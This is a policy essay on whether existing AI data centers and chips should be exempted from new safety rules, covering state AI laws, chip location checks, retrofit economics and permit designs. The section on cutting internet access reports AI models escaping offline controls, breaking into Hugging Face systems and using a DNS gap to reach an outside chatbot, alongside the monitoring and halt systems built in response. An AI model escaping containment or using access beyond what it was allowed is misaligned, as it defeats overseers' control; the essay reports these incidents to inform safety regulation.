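The companies had invested billions of dollars in these factories but had little legal basis for a challenge. In *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), a case about tea imports, the U.S. Supreme Court held that nobody has a "vested right to trade with foreign nations". The 2018 export control law also exempts the department's decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the part that lets courts set aside arbitrary decisions, so an exporter generally cannot use the reliance argument that succeeded in *DHS v. Regents*. Huizenga's amendment would extend this exemption to the chip security rules.

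A foreign data center owner therefore has much weaker protection than the owner of the facility approved in 2024. The department's leniency toward the chipmakers shows that a government may still tolerate existing capacity for practical reasons. Closing the factories would have disrupted the global supply of memory chips and angered South Korea, an ally.

### Rules on companies and their conduct

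California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train frontier models, meaning models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased model weights from theft. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

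The statute does not depend on where a company computes, so training in an older building does not exempt it. But the statute applies to the developer, not to the landlord or the owner of the chips. If the data center approved in 2024 rents its computing capacity to a frontier developer, only the developer must have a framework.

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, so a model that was already public needs no report until its developer changes it substantially. The law's duties on frameworks and incidents are not limited to new or modified models.

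New York's RAISE Act, which Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report incidents within 72 hours. Its duties begin on January 1, 2027, and do not depend on the age of a developer's facilities.

These laws apply immediately to existing capacity partly because they require little change to it. A company can publish a framework without rewiring a data hall. Because each company writes its own framework, a state cannot use the framework requirement alone to order a particular retrofit, such as a tested shutdown system. But a company that promises such a system and does not install it could face a penalty for breaking that commitment.

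The White House accord of September 2026 also concerns companies. Six signatories have agreed to form internal safety teams by December 31 and to hire outside auditors, and the government is due to set minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). These standards could well require changes at existing sites, but a company that found them too costly could withdraw from the accord.

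In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed making several such duties binding. He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block risky training, evaluators working inside AI companies, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. A building permit would not protect a company from a ban or a waiting period. The resident evaluators raise a harder question under *Cedar Point*. Congress could make their access a condition of a license, but it would first have to create the license.

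### The right to compute

Montana's SB 212, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed in April 2025, was the first "right to compute" law in the United States. It requires government restrictions on privately owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. Courts use nearly the same words when they review laws that burden fundamental rights, and laws often fail that test.

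The statute protects the computing done in a data center, which vested rights do not protect. It covers future training runs as well as current ones, and it applies equally to a data center that opens in 2030, whether or not the owner relied on an earlier approval.

If a Montana county required every large data center to test a shutdown system twice a year, it would mainly need state authority and a rational purpose under ordinary law. Under SB 212, it would also have to show that the tests were necessary and that no less restrictive rule would work. A rule that only required operators to report large training runs would be easier to defend, since it would restrict computing much less, if at all.

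The statute leaves room for some safety rules. It requires a risk management policy for critical infrastructure that an AI system controls. It also lists preventing nuisances from data center buildings as a compelling interest, so a county could act against noise or fumes with some confidence. The list is not exhaustive, and a court could add preventing the theft of model weights, but the county would have to persuade the court.

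Supporters see the law as protecting property and free expression from hasty regulation. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a group that drafts model bills for conservative state lawmakers, has adopted its own version, and legislators in New Hampshire and Ohio have proposed similar measures. The main objection is that the test requires regulators to prove a precaution is necessary while evidence about AI risks is still developing, which a county would find hard to do before anything has gone wrong.

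Because SB 212 is an ordinary statute, a later Montana legislature can amend it or pass a specific AI safety law that overrides it. It also cannot block a valid federal rule, so Congress could require the shutdown tests in Montana on the same terms as everywhere else.

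## What can be changed on AI hardware that is already installed, and how soon would exempt hardware stop mattering?

Many safety conditions, unlike a duty to publish a safety framework, require changes to equipment or to how operators run it. Operators can add reporting and location checks through software or firmware, the built-in code that runs a chip. They can cut internet access or stop jobs faster by changing their procedures. Stronger physical security and tamper-resistant enclosures require opening servers or rebuilding rooms. The software and operating changes seem to take months, while new hardware takes two years or more. By the time engineers finish a slow retrofit, the chips they are changing may be a small part of the world's computing capacity.

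### Software and firmware

A duty to report large training runs is the easiest condition to add, because whoever runs a job knows how many chips it uses and for how long, and can estimate the total operations by multiplying those figures by the chips' speed.

Location checks on exported chips are harder, though engineers have shown one working on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022. Each H100 has a unique cryptographic key that it can use to prove its identity. In a delay-based check, a landmark, which is a trusted server at a known location, sends the chip a message. The chip signs the message with its key and returns it, and the landmark times the round trip.

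Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within 5 milliseconds means the chip is at most 500 kilometers away. If the landmark is in Kuala Lumpur, the chip could be in Singapore but not in Shenzhen, some 2,500 kilometers away, because a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. Further landmarks narrow the area. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive early, so the main way to cheat is to extract the key and have a computer in Malaysia answer for a chip in China.

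The landmarks' positions also have to be correct. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a similar test of a rented cloud chip's location. One of the 169 servers that replied was registered at the wrong location, and the method discarded it because its timing was physically impossible for that location.

Supporters argue that adding location verification through firmware is cheap and could reach chips that have already left the United States. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* (2025), a few software engineers built the H100 prototype in weeks with off-the-shelf tools. It puts the typical location error at about 60 miles, which is accurate enough to identify the country in nearly every case. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites estimates that a firmware update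 would cost less than $1 million to roll out and might take only six months, while major changes to a chip's design take two to three years. The system would also need 100 to 500 landmark servers at roughly $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

These estimates assume that owners install the update, and smugglers have good reason not to. But a chip that never responds would still give investigators a lead. As of September 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) still described the firmware update as something chipmakers could do.

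The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes the Chip Security Act, argues that a mandatory tracking mechanism would create a security vulnerability. Government agencies and businesses in the United States use the same chips as foreign customers, so a hacker who broke the mechanism might learn where sensitive computers are. If Congress later required a remote off switch, a hacker might use it to disable those computers. The group cites the Clipper chip, a 1993 encryption device with a built-in way for the government to read messages. A researcher found a major flaw in it a year later, and political support collapsed.

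The off-switch objection has little force against a timing check, because the check needs no off switch and the House text does not require one. The group's worry about old chips is more serious. Flaws in a tracking mechanism could remain in them after being fixed in newer chips, so someone would have to keep patching hardware the manufacturer no longer sells. The group also points out that a chip in Singapore could belong to Google or to a shell company working for a Chinese developer, and its location does not reveal which. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), which is generally favorable to such tools, also treats network timing as insufficient on its own.

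The state already knows where the American data center approved in 2024 is, so it has no need to verify the location. Nvidia's existing verification service may be more useful. According to *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for tracking chips over mobile networks, the service can confirm which firmware an H100 is running, but not where the chip is. An inspector could use a service like that to check that an operator had installed a required update.

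### Cutting internet access and halting jobs

OpenAI rebuilt a running research system in 2026 after its models broke out of it. That July, during an internal cybersecurity test, the models got around the controls that kept them offline and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused research jobs in which a frontier model could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. Engineers reviewed the jobs one at a time before restarting them.

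OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reports "great cost and delays" to the company's research. OpenAI put riskier jobs in stronger isolation and removed shared services that a model might exploit. It also expanded its monitoring, which uses additional computing equal to roughly 20 percent of the inference, or model use, it monitors.

On September 20 an AI agent in training got past the new controls by finding a gap in the system that matches internet names to addresses, which it used to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours before staff stopped it, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its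 most capable models until October 1 and added blocks in two independent layers.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, reports that frontier training now runs offline behind three barriers: restricted permissions for the model, separate virtual machines, and a network boundary around the whole cluster. OpenAI can also halt jobs centrally. According to its *Control Room*, the system covers every research job in which a model produces output, and stops that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The halt happens in the shared infrastructure, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. If Control Room fails, the models stop too.

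The rebuild took about four and a half months, from the July break-in to the November report, with long interruptions. OpenAI mostly rents its computing capacity under long contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so it probably made many of these changes on chips and in buildings that other companies own. That is encouraging for a state that wants a tested shutdown system at a facility approved in 2024, because the tenant could install much of the system without rewiring the data hall.

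Control Room falls short of the shutdown system in that example, however, because it covers only the stage of training in which a model practices tasks. Pretraining, in which a model learns from text without producing any, would need its own halt command. A smaller operator might also take longer than OpenAI did. A halt that depends on software is also vulnerable to a model that can break software. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, reports that the models the company set to attack its barriers found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. A regulator might reasonably want a separate electrical cutoff, which does require work on the building.

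### What is hard to add later

Protecting model weights from the best-funded thieves is the hardest safety condition to add to an existing facility. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research institute RAND, defines five security levels by the attacker each should stop. Level 1 covers amateurs, level 3 covers criminal groups and insiders, and level 5 covers the top-priority operations of the most capable states. A company can do much of the work up to level 3 by keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access, and monitoring both more closely.

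To defend against the most capable attackers, RAND researchers advise starting early on isolated networks, hardware that lets people query a model without exposing its weights, and physical limits on how much data can leave a site. If a model's weights fill 2 terabytes, a thief could copy them over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 27 minutes. Limiting outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second would stretch the theft to more than 18 days, giving monitoring staff time to notice. A site used only for training could probably operate under that limit, but one that also answers millions of customers' questions probably could not, so its operator might have to split it in two.

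Tamper-resistant enclosures are another slow retrofit. One design seals an AI chip and a small security processor in a case, and tampering with the case could destroy the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that it would take one to two years to develop such a device and another year to mass-produce it and fit it to existing chips. Nobody has done this at scale, and opening and resealing servers in a working data center could easily take longer than estimated.

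### How long chips and buildings last

Companies expect AI chips to last about five or six years. In their 2025 accounts, Alphabet spread the cost of its servers over six years, Meta over five and a half, and Amazon over five for some of them. These are accounting assumptions, but high demand makes companies unlikely to retire chips early. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which opened in 2024, and part of its successor. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), a May newsletter from a research organization that tracks AI computing, reports that the hourly price of using an AI chip had risen about 30 percent that year.

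Buyers switch to newer chips much faster than owners retire old ones. By January 2026, the H100 accounted for less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

Buildings last far longer than chips. Meta spreads the cost of its buildings over 25 to 30 years, long enough for about five generations of chips. But the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and the computing power of the largest single site Epoch AI knows of has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, today's largest site would have about a tenth of the computing power of the largest one two years from now.

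### The exempt share

Epoch AI estimates in its newsletter that the world's total computing capacity tripled in 2025, and that perhaps 16 million H100 equivalents (the number of H100 chips that would provide the same capacity) were running by the end of the year. If a rule exempts everything installed today, the total keeps tripling every year and owners retire nothing, the exempt hardware will be a third of the total after one year and a ninth after two.

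Growth in AI computing capacity has probably slowed a little. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, put it at 3.3 times a year since 2022, while Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gave 2.6 times for the year to November 2026. Epoch AI also warns that spending on this scale may not continue, so the table includes slower rates.

| Yearly growth in installed compute | Exempt share after one year | After two years | After three years |
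|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 33% | 11% | 4% |
| 2.6 times | 38% | 15% | 6% |
| 2 times | 50% | 25% | 13% |
| 1.5 times | 67% | 44% | 30% |

Retirements would lower these figures, though probably not by much within three years. The exempt share of the capacity that runs AI agents should fall even faster, because newer chips are especially good at that work. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that this capacity grew nearly twice as much as raw computing power. At 4.6× a year, hardware exempted today would provide about 5 percent of it after two years.

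The table also shows how a long wait before a rule takes effect enlarges the exemption. If compute triples every year and the exemption covers whatever exists on the rule's start date, a two-year delay exempts nine times as much compute.

Exempt facilities' share of the world's computing power falls more slowly if the exemption belongs to the building and the owner may replace the chips inside. In 2025 OpenAI's electrical capacity tripled while its computing power roughly quadrupled, which implies about a third more computing per megawatt. If owners of exempt buildings matched that gain every year by replacing chips, and world computing power grew 2.6-fold a year, those buildings would still hold about 26 percent of it after two years, compared with 15 percent without upgrades.

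### The same chips can do more each year

Better algorithms let a developer get the same result from fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated the gain at about sixfold a year. At that pace, two years from now, hardware exempted today could do what would take 36 times as much hardware with today's methods. Its share of the world's compute would still be one ninth, because better algorithms would help everyone else's chips too.

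Recent models already need less computing than many outsiders thought. Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026) that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, took about five times that threshold.

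A data center with 20,000 H100s, each running at a third of its peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second, would need about 174 days to train a model with 10^26 operations. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the same center could train an equally capable model in 29 days next year and in about five days the year after.

That is an upper estimate for most owners, because leading companies keep many of their best methods secret and some improvements may work only on newer chips. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Even if the real gain were only threefold a year, the run would shrink to about 19 days within two years.

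### Are old chips like old coal plants?

Old coal plants kept a large share of the industry because they ran for decades while few new ones replaced them. An exemption for chips would stop mattering much sooner if the harm depended on what share of all computing was exempt.

An exemption would also give owners less reason to keep old chips than the Clean Air Act gave utilities to keep old boilers. If a rule exempted old chips but required new ones to carry monitoring that costs as much as OpenAI's, each unit of work on a new chip would cost about 20 percent more. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, so less than a year of progress would cancel the old chips' advantage. Scrubbers placed a roughly similar burden on new coal units, but boilers did not improve nearly as fast as chips do.

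The comparison makes an exemption for chips look worse, though, when the concern is the danger of individual models. An old boiler emitted more sulfur dioxide only if it ran longer or burned dirtier coal, and the damage grew with the tons emitted. An old chip can help train a more capable model every year, and one dangerous model or one theft of weights could do the harm a safety rule is meant to prevent. One percent of the chips running at the end of 2025 is equivalent to about 160,000 H100s, which could perform 10^26 operations in about three weeks.

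## When is exempting existing facilities justified?

Exempting an existing facility makes sense when changing it would cost more than the harm the change would prevent. This is often the case for changes to a building's location or structure, but seldom for changes to how a company runs its computers. Owners also appeal to fairness, investors' need for stable rules, and politics. Those arguments are weaker, except where a government made a specific promise.

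### Reliance on the old rules

In 1977, Congress exempted existing plants from new source review, partly because a sudden change would frustrate their owners' expectations, according to Hsu (2006). Supporters thought a democratic government should not change the rules partway through. Nashville's zoning administrator said much the same about DC BLOX.

Louis Kaplow, an economist and law professor at Harvard, thinks it is circular to justify exemptions by owners' expectations. Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, points out that owners can reasonably expect an exemption only if governments usually grant one. Their expectations therefore cannot show whether granting exemptions is the better practice.

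This is a good answer to an owner who simply assumed that the rules would stay the same, but a poor one to the Chatham County developer, which spent money relying on written confirmation from officials. Few owners could claim to have such confirmation for AI training, because the usual permits do not cover it.

A sense of unfairness can influence governments even when the owner has no legal claim. Serkin and Vandenbergh (2018) note in *Prospective Grandfathering* that even failed takings claims can create strong political pressure because the grievances behind them seem legitimate.

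### When is a retrofit worth its cost?

The best argument for exemption is that retrofitting an old facility usually costs more and achieves less than building a new one to the same standard. Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, turns this into a precise condition. A factory with an old scrubber already removes some pollution, so a better scrubber brings only the difference between the two. The owner should keep the old equipment if

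cost of the new precaution > (risk with the old one − risk with the new one) × harm

Shavell, who also teaches at Harvard, gives the example of a safety device that leaves a 7 percent chance of an accident.

| Harm from an accident | Cost of a better device | Risk with it | Expected harm prevented | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $700,000 | $20,000 | 5% | $14,000 | Keep the old device |
| $900,000 | $22,000 | 4% | $27,000 | Replace it |

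A new facility should install the better device in both cases.

The cost has to include fitting the device into an existing facility. If fitting costs $8,000 in the second case, the total rises to $30,000 and the exemption is worthwhile again. If the owner is renovating anyway and fitting costs only $1,000, the total is $23,000 and the exemption should end.

This is an economic reason for modification triggers, but only for renovations that make the retrofit cheaper. Shavell warns that a factory might give up a useful employee cafeteria because spending on it would end the exemption. At a data center, it would make sense to require tamper-resistant cases when the operator replaces the chips, since workers have to open the racks anyway, but not when it builds a parking garage.

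The same condition applies to AI safety. Suppose, as a made-up figure, that a shutdown system lasts five years. An existing data center already has a basic way to stop jobs, while a new one would have none without that system.

| | Existing data center | New data center |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the system | $60 million | $40 million |
| Yearly risk of a serious accident without it | 3 in 1,000 | 10 in 1,000 |
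| Yearly risk with it | 2 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 |
| Harm at which the system pays for itself | $12 billion | $1 billion |

If an accident would cause $5 billion of harm, the regulator should require the system at new sites and exempt the existing site. If an accident would cause $20 billion of harm, the regulator should require it at both.

Shavell's argument applies only to durable precautions, such as equipment. Inspecting a tank for leaks costs the same next year whatever the owner did this year, so there is no reason to exempt an old tank from more frequent inspections. Reporting training runs and testing a shutdown system are mostly recurring efforts, like inspections. Shavell does count staff training as partly durable, so an operator could fairly ask for time to retrain its employees.

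The case for exemption is also weaker if the owner took no precautions before. A factory's first scrubber brings as much benefit as one at a new factory, so only the extra cost of fitting it into an old building can justify an exemption. The same is true of a data center whose owner did little to prevent the theft of model weights because no rule required it.

How long an exemption should last depends on whether the costs and benefits of compliance change. Shavell defends permanent exemptions for houses that stand 30 feet from the road when a new rule requires 50, because moving a house will always be expensive and the benefit is mostly a better view. He criticizes the open-ended exemption for old power plants, because old plants cost more to maintain each year while pollution controls improve. AI chips are more like the power plants, since better algorithms let the same chips train more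 capable models every year.

### Should investors bear the risk of new rules?

Owners say that nobody will invest billions of dollars if the rules can change afterward. But Kaplow (1986) argues in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* that legal change is a risk much like any other, and that markets generally handle such risks better than government relief does.

His later article explains this with the example of building on a flood plain. If owners pay for flood damage themselves, they build less where floods are likely. If the government promises to cover half the damage, they ignore that half and build too much. A company that expects an exemption when its product turns out to be dangerous will likewise produce too much of it. An AI company that expects an exemption would have less reason to leave room for an electrical cutoff when it designs a data center.

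Shavell agrees that the prospect of stricter rules discourages investment but doubts that this is bad. Companies that meet a safety standard usually don't pay for the harm they still cause, so they tend to do too much of the risky activity.

Shavell and Kaplow disagree about exemptions, however. Shavell argues that Kaplow's objection applies to taxes and to liability that makes companies pay for all the harm they cause, but not to safety standards. If the regulator told a company which scrubber to buy, the company could not have chosen a better one in anticipation of a later rule. A good regulator would also exempt the company only when replacing the scrubber was not worth the cost. This reply is weaker for AI data centers. No earlier rule told their owners how to secure a training run, so they were free to plan for stricter rules.

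Investors can also reduce the risk by owning shares in many companies. In *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change*, Shavell (2014) finds that insurance against it is largely unavailable because a new law causes losses for many firms at once, so he generally favors milder changes. The lack of insurance matters less for Alphabet or Meta, whose shareholders can spread their money widely, than for a small developer that has put everything into one site.

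Kaplow accepts that a government that seizes property may frighten investors for years. His main analysis also assumes that the new rule is good. In 2003 he wrote that readers had sometimes overlooked such qualifications in his 1986 article, partly because of his own "excessive exuberance or carelessness". The need for stability is therefore a good reason to oppose arbitrary rules but only a weak one for exempting anyone from sound rules.

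Investors have not clearly lost confidence so far. Epoch AI's figures show that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while local governments were adopting moratoria. Much of that growth probably came from projects that companies had already committed to, so a slowdown could still follow.

### Buying votes with an exemption

Existing factories, unlike unbuilt ones, have owners, workers and representatives in the legislature. Legislators can protect their constituents by putting most of the cost on future plants, as Grist's *Moving beyond vintage-differentiated regulation* explains. Harvey's *Legal Experts Debate “Grandfathering” in Clean Air Act* (2016) reports that Richard Revesz, a critic of the Act's exemption, has also described exemptions as a way "to buy the support of existing sources".

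Exempting some facilities weakens a rule, but it is sometimes justified because the rule might not become law otherwise. Maine's governor vetoed the legislature's data center moratorium because the bill did not exempt one project in Jay.

Kaplow raises two objections to such deals. Legislators tend to protect the losers who have political influence, whether or not the reform is good. And if special interests know they will receive relief whenever they lose a privilege, they have more reason to lobby for privileges.

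An exemption can also leave existing firms better off than they would be with no rule at all, because it protects them from new competitors. This is a particular concern in AI, where a few companies control much of the capacity. If old data centers were exempt from an expensive safety rule, a startup building its first one would have to pay for safety measures that its largest rivals had avoided.

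### Are new risks worse than old ones?

Peter Huber, an engineer and lawyer, thought American law had its priorities backward. Huber (1983) observes in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* that regulators usually set standards for familiar dangers but require new products to get permission in advance. The government has to show that an old risk is serious, while the maker of a new product has to show that the product is safe. A company that could earn only $19 million from a harmless pesticide would not submit it for approval if the tests cost $20 million.

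Old risks can remain high. In 1981 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a limit on cotton dust under which the government estimated that 15 percent of textile workers would still develop a lung disease. Huber thinks Congress accepts higher risks from existing products than from new ones because people notice when they lose a familiar product, but don't know what they have lost when a new one never appears.

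Huber's argument applies strongly against exempting AI facilities by age, because an old data center and a new one can run the same model. A rule that covers only new sites would push work toward old ones, which may have weaker security. But he also warned that regulators who act before any harm has occurred tend to overestimate the risk. He would probably have objected as much to strict rules for new data centers as to lenient rules for old ones.

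Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, argue that exemptions without significant limits create bad incentives and that fairness does not justify them. A compromise is to limit the exemption, for example by setting an end date, as Revesz later proposed for power plants.

Legislators also need to choose the exemption and the new standard together, because a very strict standard for newcomers may achieve little if a generous exemption for old facilities keeps newcomers out. *Regulatory Change and Optimal Transition Relief* (Revesz and Westfahl Kong, 2011) suggests that a milder standard with a narrower exemption may work better.

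### Building early to beat a rule

Shavell notes that a firm might start a harmful activity early just to qualify for an exemption, which is one reason to grant fewer of them. Kaplow sees a particular problem when a government delays a rule and also exempts whatever exists on the day it takes effect, because companies can speed up their investments during the delay. The EU has combined a delay with such an exemption in its duties for high-risk AI systems.

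The best-known evidence that owners act before a restriction applies to them comes from forestry. Under the Endangered Species Act, a landowner whose pines attract the red-cockaded woodpecker may be barred from cutting them. The bird prefers to nest in pines more than 70 years old, so an owner can avoid the restriction by cutting the trees before they reach that age. Protecting one colony could cost an owner $30,000 to $200,000 in lost timber. A 1996 guide from the National Association of Home Builders described making land unsuitable for protected species as the "scorched earth" technique.

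In *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (2003), Lueck and Michael studied more than 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina between 1984 and 1990. Owners were more likely to cut plots closer to known woodpeckers, and they cut the trees younger. A draft follow-up by the same economists, *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act* (2004), found little evidence of early cutting in the 1990s. By then the government had proposed halving the acreage required for each colony and had begun offering some owners protection from further restrictions.

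The behavior returned in at least one town. In 2006, federal officials told residents of Boiling Spring Lakes, North Carolina, that they were mapping woodpecker habitat, according to Reason's *Woodpecker Massacre* (2006). The town issued 368 timber-cutting permits in a matter of months, largely because owners feared federal restrictions, according to *More on ESA-Induced Habitat Loss* on the law blog Volokh Conspiracy.

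These owners were escaping a rule that offered them no compensation, and many scholars cite the case as an argument for paying landowners. The case therefore shows that people respond to a rule they expect, but it does not show that exemptions are always harmful. Kaplow also treats habitat as an exception to his view, because the law depends on owners preserving something they can easily destroy.

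There is little evidence that data center developers raced to beat new rules in 2025 and 2026. Several filed plans before the local rules changed, but their reasons are unclear. Bristolville filed one day before it heard about Lordstown's ban, which could have been a race or a coincidence. The Chatham County developer was hurrying to keep its place in the queue for power.

Texas offers a better test of whether exempting existing facilities makes companies rush to connect before the deadline. Its Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025, requires data centers and other users of at least 75 megawatts to be able to cut their power use in a grid emergency, but only if they connect after December 31, 2025. Connection requests surged that year, but the exemption may not explain the surge, because a request alone did not qualify a facility for it and companies were already competing for power.

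In a clearer example, Chinese technology companies ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's H20 chips in early 2025, before the United States restricted their export that April. Fear of the restriction was probably only part of the reason, since Chinese demand for AI was also rising quickly.

Governments that act with little warning can prevent a race to build before new rules apply. In *Tahoe-Sierra*, the U.S. Supreme Court defended moratoria partly because landowners might otherwise rush to build before planners finished their work. New York's order took effect the day the governor signed it, although the legislature's bill had given developers about six weeks' notice that a pause was likely.

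### Noise next door and danger far away

There is a fairly good case for exempting an existing data center from a new noise rule. Officials can measure the noise, the harm is limited, and it stops when the owner installs quieter fans. Neighbors could usually speak at a hearing before the project went ahead, and the town collects taxes from it. If quieter fans are expensive, letting the owner wait until the old ones wear out is a reasonable compromise.

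Nobody can reliably recover stolen model weights, and a thief could use them to harm people in another country who were never given a hearing on the facility and received none of its tax revenue. A city council can accept some noise on behalf of its residents, but it has no authority to accept a severe risk on behalf of people elsewhere. The owner's reliance on the city's approval therefore counts for little against those people's interest in safety.

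Under Shavell's condition, too, a large enough harm justifies even an expensive retrofit. But nobody knows the probabilities well, and waiting for better evidence could save the owner $60 million if the risk turns out to be small. That possible saving is a sensible reason to delay a noise rule, since the damage in the meantime is modest, but a much weaker reason for delay when one theft in the meantime could do permanent harm.

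Owners could also foresee AI rules after President Biden's 2023 order on large training runs, and anyone who started building after AI executives called for oversight in September 2026 had even clearer warning. Kaplow would sometimes go further and charge companies for past harm if a product had always been dangerous. That would be excessive for a chip that became more dangerous only because algorithms improved. When circumstances change like this, he thinks a rule covering future conduct is enough.

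The cost of compliance varies more than either of these factors. Owners need no exemption for changes to software and procedures beyond a short period to comply. A temporary exemption is easier to defend for slow work such as sealing chips or rebuilding server rooms, especially if the owner will replace the chips soon.

The hardest case is an expensive retrofit that protects against a severe risk, at a site whose owner had a real promise from the government. Kaplow prefers paying owners to exempting them, because payment lets the dangerous activity stop. He prefers an exemption to a delay that gives the same amount of relief, because a delay lets new investors escape the rule too. Owners who expect payment will build too much, but payment would put the cost of the broken promise on the government that made it instead of on people the old facility might harm.

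## How could AI compute rules be written so that they can be tightened later?

A government can tighten AI compute rules later if it reserves the power to do so before companies invest and the rules apply to the computing rather than the building. It also needs to set a deadline for the regulator to review the rules, with a consequence for missing it. Regulators of rivers, dams, ships and reactors have already tried most of the possible designs.

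| Design | Main cost to the operator | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Permit that expires | Reapplying every few years | The regulator falls behind and the old terms continue |
| Reopener clause | Uncertainty about later costs | The regulator sets a high bar for using it |
| Regular safety review | Studies and upgrades at each review | Upgrades arrive years after the need is clear |
| Modification trigger | New duties after a change | Owners stay just below the trigger |
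| Phase-in period | Replacing some equipment early | The deadline comes too late |
| Duty on the operator or training run | Repeated tests and reports | Companies split runs or move them |
| Condition in a federal lease | Whatever the lease requires | Few sites have one, and a later government can drop it |
| Safety minimum plus cost test | Necessary upgrades at any price | Nobody defines the minimum |

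### Permits that expire

The Clean Water Act limits permits to discharge waste into rivers and lakes to five years. A renewed permit has to include the requirements in force at renewal, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2014). A factory that gets its permit in 2026 can therefore be held to a standard adopted in 2029 when it renews in 2031, without any argument about vested rights.

The weakness of expiring permits is that they can outlast their terms when the regulator is late. If the company sends in a complete application at least 180 days before the permit expires, the old permit stays in force until the regulator issues a new one, as the EPA explains. The EPA counts a permit as backlogged when the regulator has not renewed it within 180 days after it expired (EPA's *NPDES Permit Status Reports*). On October 1, 2024, 9,369 of the 42,608 existing individual permits under state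 programs, or 22 percent, were backlogged (EPA's *FY 2024 End of Year NPDES Individual State-Issued Existing Permit Backlog*, 2024). Of the permits that the EPA issues itself, 252 of 764, or 33 percent, were backlogged (EPA, 2024). Since 1999, the EPA has had a goal of keeping 90 percent of permits current.

The backlog varies widely between states. Indiana had 10 overdue permits out of 1,132, while Wisconsin had 982 out of 1,217. Expiry dates can evidently work, but only where the regulator keeps up. In Oregon, a 2018 court-approved settlement gives the state ten years to clear 148 backlogged permits, and it had dealt with 85 by June 2025, according to Oregon DEQ, the state's environmental agency. In October 2025, 54 percent of Oregon's permits were still in force past their expiry dates, and Oregon DEQ's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) warns that such permits may not reflect updated standards.

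An AI rule could reverse this default. If the regulator misses a renewal date, the operating rules for new sites, such as how often to test a shutdown system, could automatically apply to the existing site until the regulator decides. Construction work should wait for the decision, because making an owner rebuild a server room only because an agency was short of staff would be unfair.

A regulator can also change a water permit before it expires, but only for listed causes. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Modification or revocation and reissuance of permits* (2015), a revised general standard is usually such a cause only if the permit holder requests the change within 90 days, which few would do unless the new standard were looser. The main exceptions are standards for toxic pollutants and permits with a reopener clause, which lets the regulator change the terms for stated reasons.

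A permit can also be modified because of new information, if that information was unavailable when the regulator issued the permit and would have justified different conditions. But the rule excludes revised test methods. An AI regulator should not copy that exclusion, since researchers often discover dangerous model capabilities through better tests.

### Licenses that the regulator can reopen

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) licenses private and local government dams for up to 50 years. The law lets it alter a license only with the owner's agreement, so it writes its future powers into the license at the start. FERC's *Terms and Conditions of License for Constructed Major Project* (1975), a standard form for existing dams on federal land, obliges owners to make "reasonable modifications of the project structures and operation" that the commission later orders for fish and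 wildlife, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing.

Two Nebraska hydropower projects show what happens without a reopener clause. They operated as a unit upstream of a stretch of the Platte River that endangered whooping cranes use. Their 1941 licenses expired in 1987, and FERC then had to renew them each year on the old terms. In 1990 it ordered minimum water flows to protect the birds, but it could impose them on only one owner. The other owner, which controlled the main reservoir, had no reopener in its license and refused to cooperate. The first could not meet the minimum flows alone, so FERC suspended them. In *Platte River Whooping Crane Critical Habitat Maintenance Trust v. FERC* (1992), the D.C. Circuit upheld FERC's reading of the law, although it recognized the "incentives for delay" that the law gave owners.

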